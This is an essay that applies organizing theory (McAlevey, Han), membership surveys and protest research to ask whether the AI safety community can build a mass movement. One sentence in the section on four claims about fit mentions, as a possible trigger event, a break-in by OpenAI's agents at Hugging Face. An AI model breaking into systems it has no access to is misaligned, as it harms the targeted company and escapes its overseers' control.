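# Is the AI safety community suited to mass organizing?

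## What does mass organizing require, and what would it mean to be suited to it?

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. For most of the field's history, its people worked out of public view, writing research papers, taking jobs at the companies that build the most capable models, and briefing officials. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, calls this the "inside game" in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* It credits insiders with transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act and in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded.

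Some members of the field now lead marches. On July 11, 2026, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, led a crowd past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for Stop the AI Race, a group that wants every lab to promise to pause if the others do. Financial Express, in *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), put the crowd at about 400. Hindustan Times, in *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, put it at half that and reported that the marchers included a fellow of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reported that a February march in London, which the campaign group PauseAI helped to arrange, had an estimated 300 people at its peak, up from a few dozen at PauseAI's protest the summer before. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that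 hundreds marched there again later in the year. These crowds are small for either city, and people in the field disagree about whether it has the members, manner and skills to gather large ones.

The rationalists are the people around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and related blogs. They try to reason well by studying cognitive biases and attaching probabilities to their beliefs, and they admire people who change their minds in public. Yudkowsky had written about the danger of superhuman AI for years before he started the forum, and his readers came to share his worry well before many academics took it seriously.

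Effective altruism (EA) grew up around a few Oxford philosophers at about the same time. Its adherents ask how to do the most good with their money or careers, using evidence where they have it and estimates of expected impact where they do not. Many began by giving to global health charities. A good number then concluded that they could do more good by reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. EA donors became a main source of funding for AI safety, and EA career advice led people to work in the field.

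AI safety researchers are defined by their work, whatever their beliefs. Some study how to make models do what their developers intend, some test models for dangerous abilities, and others write policy. Many came through LessWrong or an effective altruism (EA) student group, read the same forums and get grants from the same donors. Others came from computer science or law and have no ties to LessWrong or EA. The term "AI safety community" covers these researchers and the policy staff, funders and volunteers around them. One person can be a rationalist, an effective altruist and a safety researcher, but an effective altruist who works on malaria is outside the community.

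### Advocacy, mobilizing and organizing

In *No Shortcuts* (2016), Jane McAlevey, a longtime union organizer and chief negotiator, sorted attempts at social change into advocacy, mobilizing and organizing. In advocacy, lawyers, researchers, pollsters and communications firms do the work, and ordinary people have no real part in it. McAlevey grants that advocacy got seat belts into cars and dangerous toys off the shelves, but she objects that it doesn't change the balance of power. Most of what the AI safety community has done, including its papers and briefings, is advocacy in this sense.

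Mobilizing turns out large numbers of people, but in McAlevey's unflattering account they are often the same committed activists who come to every rally, and the professional staff who choose the goal mainly want enough people for a good photograph. Organizing aims to involve people who have never taken part and do not think of themselves as activists. They help plan and work out who holds power over the issue, and they win through their ability to withhold something others need, such as labor or votes. Organizers may also call rallies, but McAlevey treats the rally as a tactic.

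Hahrie Han, a political scientist, drew a similar distinction in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014). She defines mobilizing as "strategies intended to activate people already motivated for action", while organizing cultivates the motivation, skill and capacity that people need to do more and to lead. She adds a third type, the lone wolf, who, she told the political science site Good Authority, seeks power through information such as legal briefs, public comments and research. Joy Cushman, an organizer whom Han quotes, distinguishes the three by whether they decide to engage other people and whether they decide to invest in those people's development. An organizer does both, a mobilizer only engages people, and a lone wolf does neither.

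Han views mobilizing more favorably than McAlevey does, and thinks the best groups both mobilize and organize. They disagree more about whom an organizer should work with. McAlevey wants organizing to happen inside a structure that people already belong to, as the labor movement did on the shop floor and the civil rights movement did in the black church. In a workplace or congregation of 500, an organizer can get a list of names, approach everyone on it, interested or not, and tell when she has reached a majority. McAlevey contrasts this with "self-selecting" groups, whose members turn up because they already care, and she places the organizations that Han studied among them.

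The members of an AI safety group are self-selected almost by definition. If the group trained its volunteers very well, Han would call that organizing, but McAlevey would probably call it developing activists, because every volunteer was already worried about AI before joining. Whether the community is suited to organizing therefore depends a good deal on whose standard one applies, and McAlevey's is harder to meet.

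She defends the harder standard with history. She credits organizing with the lasting victories of the labor and civil rights movements between the 1930s and the early 1970s, and blames the weaker record since then on a drift toward advocacy and mobilizing. The timing fits, but she also describes a campaign by large companies over the same decades to undo those victories through trade rules and judicial appointments. That campaign could have set the movements back even if they had kept organizing as before.

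### Han's comparison of active and less active chapters

Han's own study offers better evidence because she compared similar groups. According to *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a summary that an organizer at EA Netherlands wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, Han spent two years with twelve local chapters, six from each of two national associations. She gave the associations the pseudonyms People for the Environment and the National Association of Doctors. She sorted the chapters into six pairs that each worked on the same issue, in the same kind of community, with the same kind of recruit, but one chapter in each pair had far more active members. Charisma, a catchy message or a friendly city could not easily explain the difference, so she looked at what the chapters did.

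The sharpest contrast was in social events. All three active environmental chapters held events that combined politics with socializing, such as dinners, happy hours and bike rides, and none of the three less active ones did. At one phone bank Han watched, volunteers spent at least the first 15 minutes over snacks, and a man who had finished his calls stayed to keep his friends company. Active chapters also let volunteers plan events and make real decisions about them. In a less active chapter, a leader said that a staff member assigned activists their tasks to make it easy for them. Two of the active chapters put people on teams with a defined goal and an end date, while other chapters left them on standing committees that could continue for years without clear direction.

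The less active chapters tended toward work that people do alone. Their leaders talked about newsletters, websites and social media posts. One chapter's strategy was to produce research reports for decision-makers, and in practice one expert wrote them. This kind of work is familiar in the AI safety field.

Han followed the comparison with field experiments. *How Do Effective Associations Spur Citizen Engagement?* (2013), her brief on the research, reports that new members who got a special welcome message were more than twice as likely to take part in further activities as those who did not get one. *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016) describes three experiments on what Han calls a relational context, in which the organization treats the member as someone it has a continuing relationship with. People treated this way were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others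 and attend meetings.

This evidence has limits as a guide for the AI safety community. Han measured engagement, and an engaged group may still fail to change a law. One kind of chapter in her research had won in the past by submitting a legal brief, and its members had reasonably concluded that expertise wins. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the paired chapters. Some of the less active ones skipped the happy hours partly because too few people would have come. Edward Walker, a sociologist, made a related argument in a series of essays on the book by Stepick, Rule and colleagues (2015). He argued that groups do not choose their strategy freely, since money, available models and the weakness of the opponent push them toward one or another. The experiments resolve part of this problem, but they tested messages and small gestures, and none randomly assigned chapters to two years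 of coaching.

Another limit is the sample, which Han acknowledged in the same series was mostly white and middle or upper class. In *Building activism*, Brian Martin doubted whether findings from American environmental and medical groups would hold elsewhere. The AI safety community's members have much more in common with doctors and environmentalists than with warehouse workers. Han's study is fair evidence that educated professionals can organize people like themselves, but almost no evidence about whether they can organize anyone else.

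### An organizer's work, step by step

An organizer first works out who could grant the demand and what that person needs from others. Rutgers' *How Jane McAlevey Transformed Labor Movement* calls this a power-structure analysis. Most groups never map the ordinary people who might join, but McAlevey insists that organizers do this too, recording by name who listens to whom and why.

The organizer draws that map through one-to-one conversations, in person where she can. In a workplace she has to reach everybody, and most of them did not ask to be reached. She asks what is wrong and what the person would want changed, and listens more than she argues. She also tries to learn whom the others trust, the people McAlevey calls organic leaders. They seldom have a title or think of themselves as leaders, and the loudest enthusiast is often not one of them. Because an organic leader brings followers,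 McAlevey would rather train one than a roomful of random volunteers.

A good organizing conversation ends with a small request. Han describes effective associations as offering something easy to very large numbers of people, usually online, to find out who might do more. They then draw some of those people into harder tasks shared with others, and build relationships with them along the way. A petition is useful to an organizer mainly because she learns from the signatures whom to call.

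Volunteers then receive training, mostly on the job, and active groups also discuss what their work has achieved, some of them every week. Han describes a doctor, whom she calls Dale, who volunteered at a phone bank. Other leaders then asked him to organize and run one himself, and helped him do it. Dale can now run phone banks without the people who taught him, and he can teach someone else, so the group can grow faster than its staff. In the 2012 Obama campaign, by Han's count in the Good Authority interview, some 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighborhood teams, which brought in 2.2 million volunteers. That is roughly 73 people for every volunteer leader, and no campaign could have hired that many supervisors.

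Finally, the organizer checks whether the leaders can lead, using what McAlevey calls a structure test. In the simplest example, from Philip Locker's review of *No Shortcuts*, the organizer counts how many workers the leaders in each department can get to wear a union sticker on an agreed day. Suppose a hospital has two wards of 40 nurses each, and the supposed leader on the first gets 30 nurses to wear stickers while the one on the second gets five. The organizer learns that she picked the wrong person on the second ward before a strike vote depends on it. The tests grow riskier as the campaign goes on, from coming to a meeting, to wearing a button in front of the boss, to walking out.

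In an interview with The Nation, McAlevey contrasted structure tests with polls, and the distinction matters for AI. In a survey of the British public by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. An organizer cannot tell from that figure who would give up an evening for the issue, or who could bring ten others. An organizer learns little more from a march. Whether the San Francisco crowd was 200 or 400, there was no defined group to measure the turnout against, and nobody could say afterward which marcher had brought whom.

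All of this is slow and costs money. David Karpf, a political scientist, once chaired a Sierra Club committee that paid for organizers at the club's 20 most promising sites. He recalled in the series by Stepick and colleagues that the chapters loved the program and that it met its goals. The club still closed it, because the few large donors who paid for it did not share the enthusiasm. Han argued in *Civic Associations and Political Activism in Health & Environmental Politics* (2013) that groups invest deeply in leaders only when their strategy leaves them no other way to get what they want. A community with good access to officials and a few generous funders has had less need than most to learn to do this work.

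### Four claims about fit

People who call the AI safety community unsuited to mass organizing may mean any of several things, and a remedy for one would not fix another. The movement's small size so far does not settle whether any of them is true. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence by a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argued that no such movement yet existed and listed what one would need: a widely felt grievance, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. Organizers cannot create a trigger event, and most people at the time liked their chatbots. If crowds grow after a shock such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, the earlier crowds may have been small more because of conditions in 2025 than because of the organizers. A fair assessment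 would compare the community's organizers with other people trying to organize on AI in the same months.

Such people now exist. A co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped to start Pull the Plug in Britain. The partners that Irreplaceable listed for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* on October 20, 2026 range from a nurses' union to AI safety groups. The walkout included a rally outside OpenAI, which KQED covered in *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026).

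One claim is that the community lacks the demographics and networks for mass organizing. If its members mostly know other graduates in technology and policy, they have no way into a hospital ward or a congregation, however well they might talk to people there. Evidence against this would be a group that community members started and in which, after a year or two, most active members had no earlier tie to EA, LessWrong or the technology industry. The evidence would be stronger if those people had joined through members' personal contacts, since a news story can bring strangers to any group. A union endorsement that rests on one friendly official would be weak evidence. As in the ward test, what matters is how many of the union's members would turn up.

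Someone who knows plenty of nurses may still put them off through habits of speech and thought. Rationalists like to hedge and correct errors, and they distrust slogans. An organizer starts from what the other person is angry about. The San Francisco marchers complained of rents and lost jobs as well as extinction, and an organizer who believes extinction is the real issue has to be willing to spend an hour talking about rents. Some people in the community may also simply dislike protesting. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, said the group's protests are often small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Han's method could test whether rationalist habits of speech and thought drive newcomers away. A study would compare pairs of chapters of one organization in similar towns, one led by LessWrong regulars and the other by people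 from outside that community, and count how many newcomers are still coming after six months. If the numbers match, the habits do no harm, at least to recruitment.

Lack of skill is the most hopeful diagnosis, since people can learn to organize. Dale, for example, was a doctor who had to learn to run phone banks. The community may already have half of the skill, which is building a committed core. The EA Netherlands organizer who summarized Han's book thought that EA groups had put too much effort into this and too little into reaching large numbers. The diagnosis would be wrong if members could already take strangers from a first conversation to leading others, and do it repeatedly. If experienced organizers trained them for a year and their groups still stalled, skill would not be all they lacked, and the trouble would lie in their networks or their manner.

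The remaining claim is about relative usefulness, and it could hold even for members who organize very well. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, a task should go to the person who gives up least by doing it, even if someone else would do it better. Suppose a policy researcher could spend a month either writing a briefing that an official will use or recruiting 20 volunteers, while a former union organizer could write a briefing that nobody reads or recruit 15. The researcher is better at both jobs, but sending her to recruit instead of the organizer gains five volunteers and loses the useful briefing, so most people would have her write. This argument applies only to people who would have to give up useful work to organize. Many of those willing to organize may be students, or engineers in unrelated jobs with free weekends, who have no such work to give up. The argument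 would also be weaker for the researcher if officials read her briefings and agreed with them but did nothing until voters in their districts began to call.

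## Who belongs to the AI safety community, and whom can it reach?

Very few people work on AI safety for a living, and hardly any of them are paid to organize the public. In September 2025 the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022, according to an estimate that adds up the staff of 115 organizations. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The groups that focused mainly on advocacy had about 80 staff, including 20 at PauseAI, and some of those 80 wrote forecasts or briefed officials rather than organizing the public.

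The estimate is rough, and it covers only organizations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it leaves out academics who do similar research under another name. It counted 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there said the center had about 18. It also counted 25 people at a Cambridge institute, where a staff member said that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the risks in question. The field would still be small after corrections like these. The estimate also leaves out volunteers, which is a more serious omission for a popular movement.

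Surveys of effective altruists and rationalists give some idea of who might volunteer. Effective altruists' 2024 survey of their own movement received 2,078 responses, and LessWrong's 2023 census received 558. *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers 5,975 readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many rationalists follow. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares those readers with respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

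| | Effective altruists, 2024 | LessWrong users, 2023 | Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | US adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 32 | 31 | 38 | 50 |
| Men | 69% | 76% | 88% | 45% |
| White | 75% | 79% | 87% | 70% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | no figure | 70% | 88% | 36% |
| No religion | no figure | 91% | 77% | 27% |

The columns are not exactly comparable. The first two surveys asked about gender and the others about sex, which partly explains why LessWrong users look less male than the blog's readers. LessWrong respondents were 89% male by sex at birth. The American figure for white people includes Hispanic people who identify as white, while the LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten figures exclude them, so the racial gap is wider than it looks. Black respondents made up 18% of the American sample and less than 1% of either group of rationalists.

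Conservatives are scarce too. Among the effective altruists, 70% placed themselves on the left or center left and 4.5% on the right. LessWrong users were more mixed, with 32% calling themselves liberals, 25% libertarians and 22% social democrats, but only 2% called themselves conservatives. Among Astral Codex Ten readers, 65% were Democrats and 10% were Republicans. The General Social Survey found 28% and 26% among Americans overall, with most of the rest calling themselves independent. A campaign that needs Republican votes in Congress would start with few members who could talk to Republican voters as fellow Republicans. Many of its members would also be unable to vote in American elections, since half of the LessWrong respondents lived in other countries.

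These people all volunteered to answer, and nobody has a full list of effective altruists or rationalists from which to draw a random sample. The researchers who ran the effective altruism survey suspect that committed members answered more often than casual ones. Three quarters of LessWrong's respondents found the census on the site, so it probably missed people who come to meetups but seldom read LessWrong. Many Astral Codex Ten readers have nothing to do with AI safety. Only 17% of those who answered were extremely worried about existential risk from AI, and 35% were worried little or not at all.

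An amateur made the comparison with the General Social Survey, relying heavily on AI-written code, and told readers to be suspicious of the results. The American sample is 55% women, which suggests that the author did not weight it to match the population. Even allowing for errors of that size, a readership that is 88% male is not representative of the country.

The membership is changing slowly. The average age of effective altruists who answered the survey rose from 27 in 2014 to 32 in 2024, and fewer than a quarter are now students. The share who were not white rose from 17% in 2018 to 25% in 2024, while the share of women fell from 30% to 26%. Far fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022, so small recent shifts may only reflect who replied. Women were more likely than men to choose careers in community building and communication, so the members most inclined to organize may be a little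 less male than the rest.

The movement also wants to grow. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported that engagement with its programs rose by 20 to 25% in 2025. CEA says it seeks growth because the world's most pressing problems need "more talented people aimed at solving them". Recruiting for talent is unlikely to bring in many warehouse workers, though it makes sense for filling research jobs.

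Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd at the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026 as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white", much as one would expect from the surveys. This is the impression of one reporter who attended, the crowd was at most a couple of hundred people, and nobody counted the marchers by sex or race. An AI-generated picture in some coverage of the event showed a different sort of protest, with a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman with a megaphone and a banner about saving jobs.

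### Joining through friends

A narrow membership might limit growth because most people join movements through someone they know. The sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson made the classic case for this in *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980). They combined their own data with figures from earlier studies of how people had joined political and religious movements. In nearly every movement, personal ties had brought in more members than the media or approaches to strangers. About four fifths of the American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, had joined through people they already knew. Hare Krishna was an exception because its devotees lived largely apart from outsiders and so had to look for recruits in public places.

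Snow and his colleagues concluded that a movement grows faster when its members belong to many other groups than when they mostly know each other. This suggests slower growth for the AI safety community, which draws on a few professions. However, they asked only members how they joined, so they could not tell whether having friends in the movement was just as common among people who didn't join.

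Doug McAdam, another sociologist, found a way around this in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986). He studied Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that took mostly white students from the North to Mississippi to register black voters and teach in summer schools. Three people on the project were murdered before most of the volunteers had arrived. McAdam found the original application forms and used them to compare 720 people who went with 239 who were accepted but withdrew. The two groups held much the same views on civil rights. Applicants had also listed people who should be kept informed about their summer, and from these lists McAdam found that those who went had more than twice as many close ties to other volunteers as those who withdrew.

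McAdam's result is more encouraging for the AI safety community than Snow's. McAdam studied only people who had already applied, so his figures explain who follows through on a demanding commitment and have little to do with how outsiders first hear of a cause. A close-knit community should be good at getting its members to follow through. Elliot Callender told Marketplace, the American radio program, that he had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, and people are more likely to do that if their friends are there too. But close friendships within the community don't bring in people who have no friends there.

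Few LessWrong users found the site through a friend. In the 2023 census, 28% of respondents said they found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, and another 16% came through a link on Alexander's blog. Only 11% came through a friend, or 13% among those who had joined within the past five years. Most respondents had never been to a meetup. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains existential risk to the general public, also came in through reading. Transformer reports that he had worked in television and video in Baltimore for decades and knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME.

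Writing can reach strangers, so a movement that recruits through it depends less on whom its members know. But recruiting this way also selects for people who enjoy that kind of writing. Of the LessWrong respondents who gave a field of work or study, more than half were in computing, and only ten were in medicine. An organizer would want recruits like Sherman, but a campaign could not plan on finding a few thousand more by waiting for people like him to pick up a magazine.

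Growth by itself would not fix this. Suppose 100 software engineers each recruit two people, and nine in ten of those recruits also work in software. The group now has 300 members, but only 20 work outside software. Those 20 have little influence at work if they are scattered across 20 workplaces. But if they are all nurses at one hospital, and their colleagues trust some of them, an organizer has a way into that hospital and would probably gain more from training them than from recruiting another 200 engineers. The overall percentages in a membership survey could be almost the same in both cases.

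### What onlookers see

A protest also has to persuade people who only see it on the news, and the marchers' appearance may affect these viewers before they read any signs. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that demonstrators try to look worthy, united, numerous and committed. For example, they show worthiness by behaving well and looking respectable, and commitment by turning out in the rain.

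Ruud Wouters, a political scientist, added diversity to Tilly's list and tested all five qualities in *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019). He showed people different versions of news reports about a demonstration. In one version the crowd might be small and uniform, and in another large and mixed. He randomly assigned viewers to versions, so their earlier opinions could not explain why one version persuaded more people than another. Demonstrators who displayed the five qualities won more support, partly because viewers identified with them more. A viewer is more likely to see someone like herself in a crowd of pensioners, students and nurses than in a crowd of young men from the software industry.

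The San Francisco crowd did well on some of these standards and badly on others. Earnest people who march peacefully look worthy enough. Commitment is a strength of the wider community. One young man told Marketplace that he had turned down an Amazon job paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship that paid a third as much. But the march was small and not very diverse, and an onlooker might also have struggled to see what it was united behind. Transformer reports that one sign demanded a pause from anyone not "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about the OpenAI board's reason for dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Few people outside the industry would have caught it.

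Officials may judge a crowd differently than the public does. For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave ran a similar experiment on Belgian national and regional politicians, varying Tilly's four original qualities. The crowd's size and unity moved the politicians most. The experiment did not test diversity, so it gives no reason to think that a more mixed crowd of the same size would impress a legislator. It does suggest a risk in broadening the movement. Nurses, parents and AI researchers marching together will probably make a larger crowd, but they will look divided if each group brings a separate demand.

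Neither experiment involved a protest about AI, and both measured what people thought right after a short news report. Real viewers see many reports, some of them hostile, and forget most of them. The findings are decent evidence that a protest's composition affects first impressions, but an organizer can't use them to estimate how many votes or how much public support a more diverse march would gain.

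### Who is worried about AI

The community's make-up matters more because the people most worried about AI don't seem to be young male graduates like many of its members. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by Seismic, a group that studies public opinion on AI, as finding that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. This could mean that more than twice as many women were concerned or that women's concern was stronger. Either way, men outnumber women by more than two to one in the survey of effective altruists and by far more among Astral Codex Ten readers, so both groups have more trouble attracting the sex that worries more.

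Women may have good reason to worry about their jobs. Transformer also cites a United Nations report which found that mostly female occupations were almost twice as likely as mostly male ones to have high potential for automation. Fear for jobs is common among Americans in general. In the 2024 General Social Survey, 40% of roughly 1,500 respondents were somewhat worried that AI would take over many jobs, and another 28% were extremely worried. Opinion has not obviously softened since. In an early 2026 NBC News poll that Transformer describes, voters' net view of AI was worse than that of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency.

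In the Seismic poll, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so the large audience these figures suggest may not be easy to recruit. Women may be missing from AI safety marches partly because the marches are about a danger that few women or men put first. If that is the main reason, having more women hand out the same leaflets would not help much. The community would also have to campaign on jobs or children's safety, and some members fear that existential risk would then drop out of any bill that passed.

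It is also unclear how far worry leads to action. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that organizers should put the people most affected at the center because they "are going to fight the hardest". Transformer's examples are first-generation college graduates who can't find work, women whom strangers have humiliated with fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi. The AI safety community includes few people from these groups. McCoy's rule comes from organizers' experience and often holds. But the Freedom Summer volunteers risked their lives to fight voting rules that did not apply to them, and people who believe that AI may kill everyone have at least as personal a stake as someone who fears losing a job.

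### What a narrow group can still reach

Educated people who are not typical of the public have filled many protests. The Pew Research Center estimated that nearly half of those who joined the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests were white. American protesters tend to be young, well educated and on the left, a description that also fits effective altruists fairly well. The two groups differ most in sex ratio and field of study, with effective altruists leaning toward mathematical and technical subjects. So the community's education and politics are poor reasons to call it unfit to protest, though its shortage of women and concentration in one industry are better ones.

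Freedom Summer's volunteers were also a narrow group. Many came from well-off families and studied at the country's leading universities. The civil rights organizers who recruited them saw a use for this. They expected newspapers and the federal government to pay more attention to violence in Mississippi once the sons and daughters of influential white families were there. The volunteers could help black Mississippians without resembling them, because they had connections that black Mississippians lacked. But they could do little without the black organizers who had spent years in Mississippi before they came and the local families who housed them.

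The AI safety community's most unusual connections are to the companies that build AI. In LessWrong's census, 16% of respondents worked on or studied AI, and another 35% worked in or studied practical computing. By the 2025 estimate of the field's size, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together employed about 90 of the 620 technical safety staff. Many more people at these companies have friends or former classmates in the field.

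Those employees could matter a lot despite being few. Transformer argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large companies, and that researchers writing papers have much less. A company can replace a skilled AI researcher only slowly and at great expense. An AI company is also a workplace, the kind of setting where McAlevey wants organizing to happen. Quite a few AI safety volunteers could meet workers there by coming to lunch as an employee's guest, whereas few could get a hearing from the staff of a hospital.

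Even if the community can reach these employees, they may not use their leverage for safety. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff showed that they could overrule a board, but the decision they reversed had the votes of two directors with links to effective altruism. Employees who own shares in an AI company also stand to lose a lot of money if it slows down.

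A 2026 picnic in San Francisco shows how much work remains in reaching even people who live nearby. Dony Christie, a community organizer, held it in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss calls for a slowdown. He told Marketplace that he hoped people from the two companies could meet there and "work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came over the afternoon, from startups, large technology firms, research nonprofits and activist groups. None of those whom Marketplace quoted worked at Anthropic or OpenAI.

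Closeness to the industry may also put off people outside it. In a survey about two years before Transformer's article, 17 AI safety experts described the mistakes they thought the community was making, and one of their main complaints was that it was too insular. One of them, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing group METR, said that if people who were very worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. A union member who hears that AI safety people helped found Anthropic and still have friends there could reasonably wonder whose side they are on.

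The community has other connections that could be useful. Almost half of the effective altruists in the 2024 survey were vegan or vegetarian, and some of those who work on animal welfare have been to protests. Students in the community can reach other students. But these connections would put little pressure on a senator from Ohio, where few voters are AI researchers or effective altruists. Sherman suggested to Transformer that the community find "regular people" who would talk about AI in their own communities, so that the message did not come from strangers. In Ohio, the community would have to find such people and let them talk about AI in their own way.

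## Do the community's habits of thought and speech hinder collective action?

In LessWrong's first year, rationalists began to criticize their own ability to act together. Yudkowsky (2009) compared two fundraising appeals in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*. At the synagogue he attended as a boy, the rabbi and the treasurer explained what the congregation needed, and members called out their pledges from their seats. Years later he wrote an appeal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety nonprofit he helped found, and sent it to mailing lists full of programmers, science fiction fans and other technophiles.

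Almost immediately, people began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the institute's mission. Others suggested other sources of money but didn't offer to approach them. Donations were arriving meanwhile, some with warm private notes, but no donor told the mailing lists. Someone who gave on the first day and read the lists on the second would have found only arguments that giving was a mistake.

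Yudkowsky blamed rationalists' difficulty acting together on a culture in which people show their intelligence by objecting. He wrote that his crowd would want to flee a conference talk if three people in a row simply praised it, though nobody minds when three in a row criticize the speaker's slides. He also blamed embarrassment about strong feelings, since many technophiles think a rational person should be detached. He wanted rationalists to practice agreeing as well as disagreeing, even if that meant wearing a uniform for a day and applauding the speaker, but he did not want them to silence dissent as cults do.

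This account covers a single appeal, as remembered by the man who was asking for the money. He didn't say how much money the appeal lost because donors stayed silent, and some readers may have had good reasons not to give. Still, what he describes could happen to any campaign.

### How silence can stop a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter explained how a small gap among the first people to act can stop everyone else. His main example was a riot. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must join before she will. Once that many have joined, the benefits of joining, as she sees them, begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

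In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The riot stops at one person, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

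The same result follows from a short equation. Write r(t) for the number who have joined after t rounds, and F(x) for the number of people whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

In the original crowd, one person acts without waiting for anyone else, a second joins once one person is acting, a third joins once two are, and so on until 100 people are acting. In the altered crowd, nobody is willing to join when only one person is acting, so the first person acts alone.

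Unlike Granovetter's rioters, who can see how many others have joined, Yudkowsky's donors could not see each other. Suppose the original 100 people are deciding whether to give to a charity, and the one with threshold 0 gives without telling anybody. The person with threshold 1 sees no donors and keeps her money, and so does everyone else. The charity receives one donation, though the same people would have made 100 if they could have seen each other give.

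Real crowds are less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that Granovetter did not test his model on data. They ran simulations in which people sometimes join a little before their threshold is reached or hold back a little after. In one version, people departed from their thresholds only about 3% of the time on average, but this was enough to remove most of the effect of one missing person, because some people joined early by chance and filled the gap. So a single shy donor probably won't ruin a campaign. But people who join early can encourage others only if others see them join, so a custom of keeping quiet about one's support would do more damage than one shy donor.

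The AI safety community probably has plenty of people with a threshold of 0, meaning they will act even if nobody else does. It admires such people, and some of its members have demonstrated outside AI companies for weeks. It may have too few people who will join once five others have, but nobody has measured this.

Granovetter also warned against judging what people want from what a crowd does. Elmore made a similar point in late 2025, when she told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that they had stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss her strategy. Turnout alone doesn't show whether her complaint was justified. Many of them may have been waiting for a bigger crowd, or they may have stayed home because they thought a pause was a bad idea, in which case the turnout reflected their opinion fairly well.

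### Politics and the fear of distortion

Another Yudkowsky essay, *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), may have done more to keep rationalists out of politics. He wrote that people treat political arguments as soldiers. Once they have chosen a side, they feel they must support every argument for it, and admitting that one is weak feels like treason. He added that sensible scientists can turn into "slogan-chanting zombies" when an issue divides the parties.

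This describes a real danger for a campaigner. A person who has spent a year demanding a pause will not welcome good evidence that a pause would do harm. But Yudkowsky was mostly giving advice on how to teach reasoning. He told writers to avoid examples from current politics where they could, because readers would get angry and miss the lesson. He added that he was not telling anyone to stay out of politics.

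Rationalists have argued ever since about whether the slogan in his title did more harm than the essay did good. In 2012, a LessWrong member wrote a response whose title called the slogan itself a mind-killer, and in 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum called politics a blind spot of effective altruism. These titles show that some members think the community avoids politics too much, but they don't show how many members stayed out of politics because of the essay.

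Some of the essay's advice would help a campaign. Yudkowsky advised writers not to blame the whole Republican Party for a policy they criticize, since some readers may be Republicans who think a few people are at fault. AI safety campaigners need votes from both parties, and an activist who followed this rule at a town meeting would keep more of her audience than one who opened with a joke about the president.

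Effective altruists had a different reason to avoid mass audiences. They thought mass communication would garble their ideas. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017), a post for the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared the problem to the children's game of Telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes down a line. Vaughan rated a way of spreading ideas by how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can cover them, how much feedback the speaker gets, and whether the setting lets listeners change their minds. A political fight on Twitter fails on all four criteria, while a long conversation in person does well.

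Vaughan's main example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Philosophers had defended it with careful arguments about who would otherwise take the job and what else the person could do. Newspapers turned these arguments into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan worried that people who heard only the simple version might dislike it and never listen to the full one. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* concluded that concern for fidelity favors local conversations and detailed research over the mass media.

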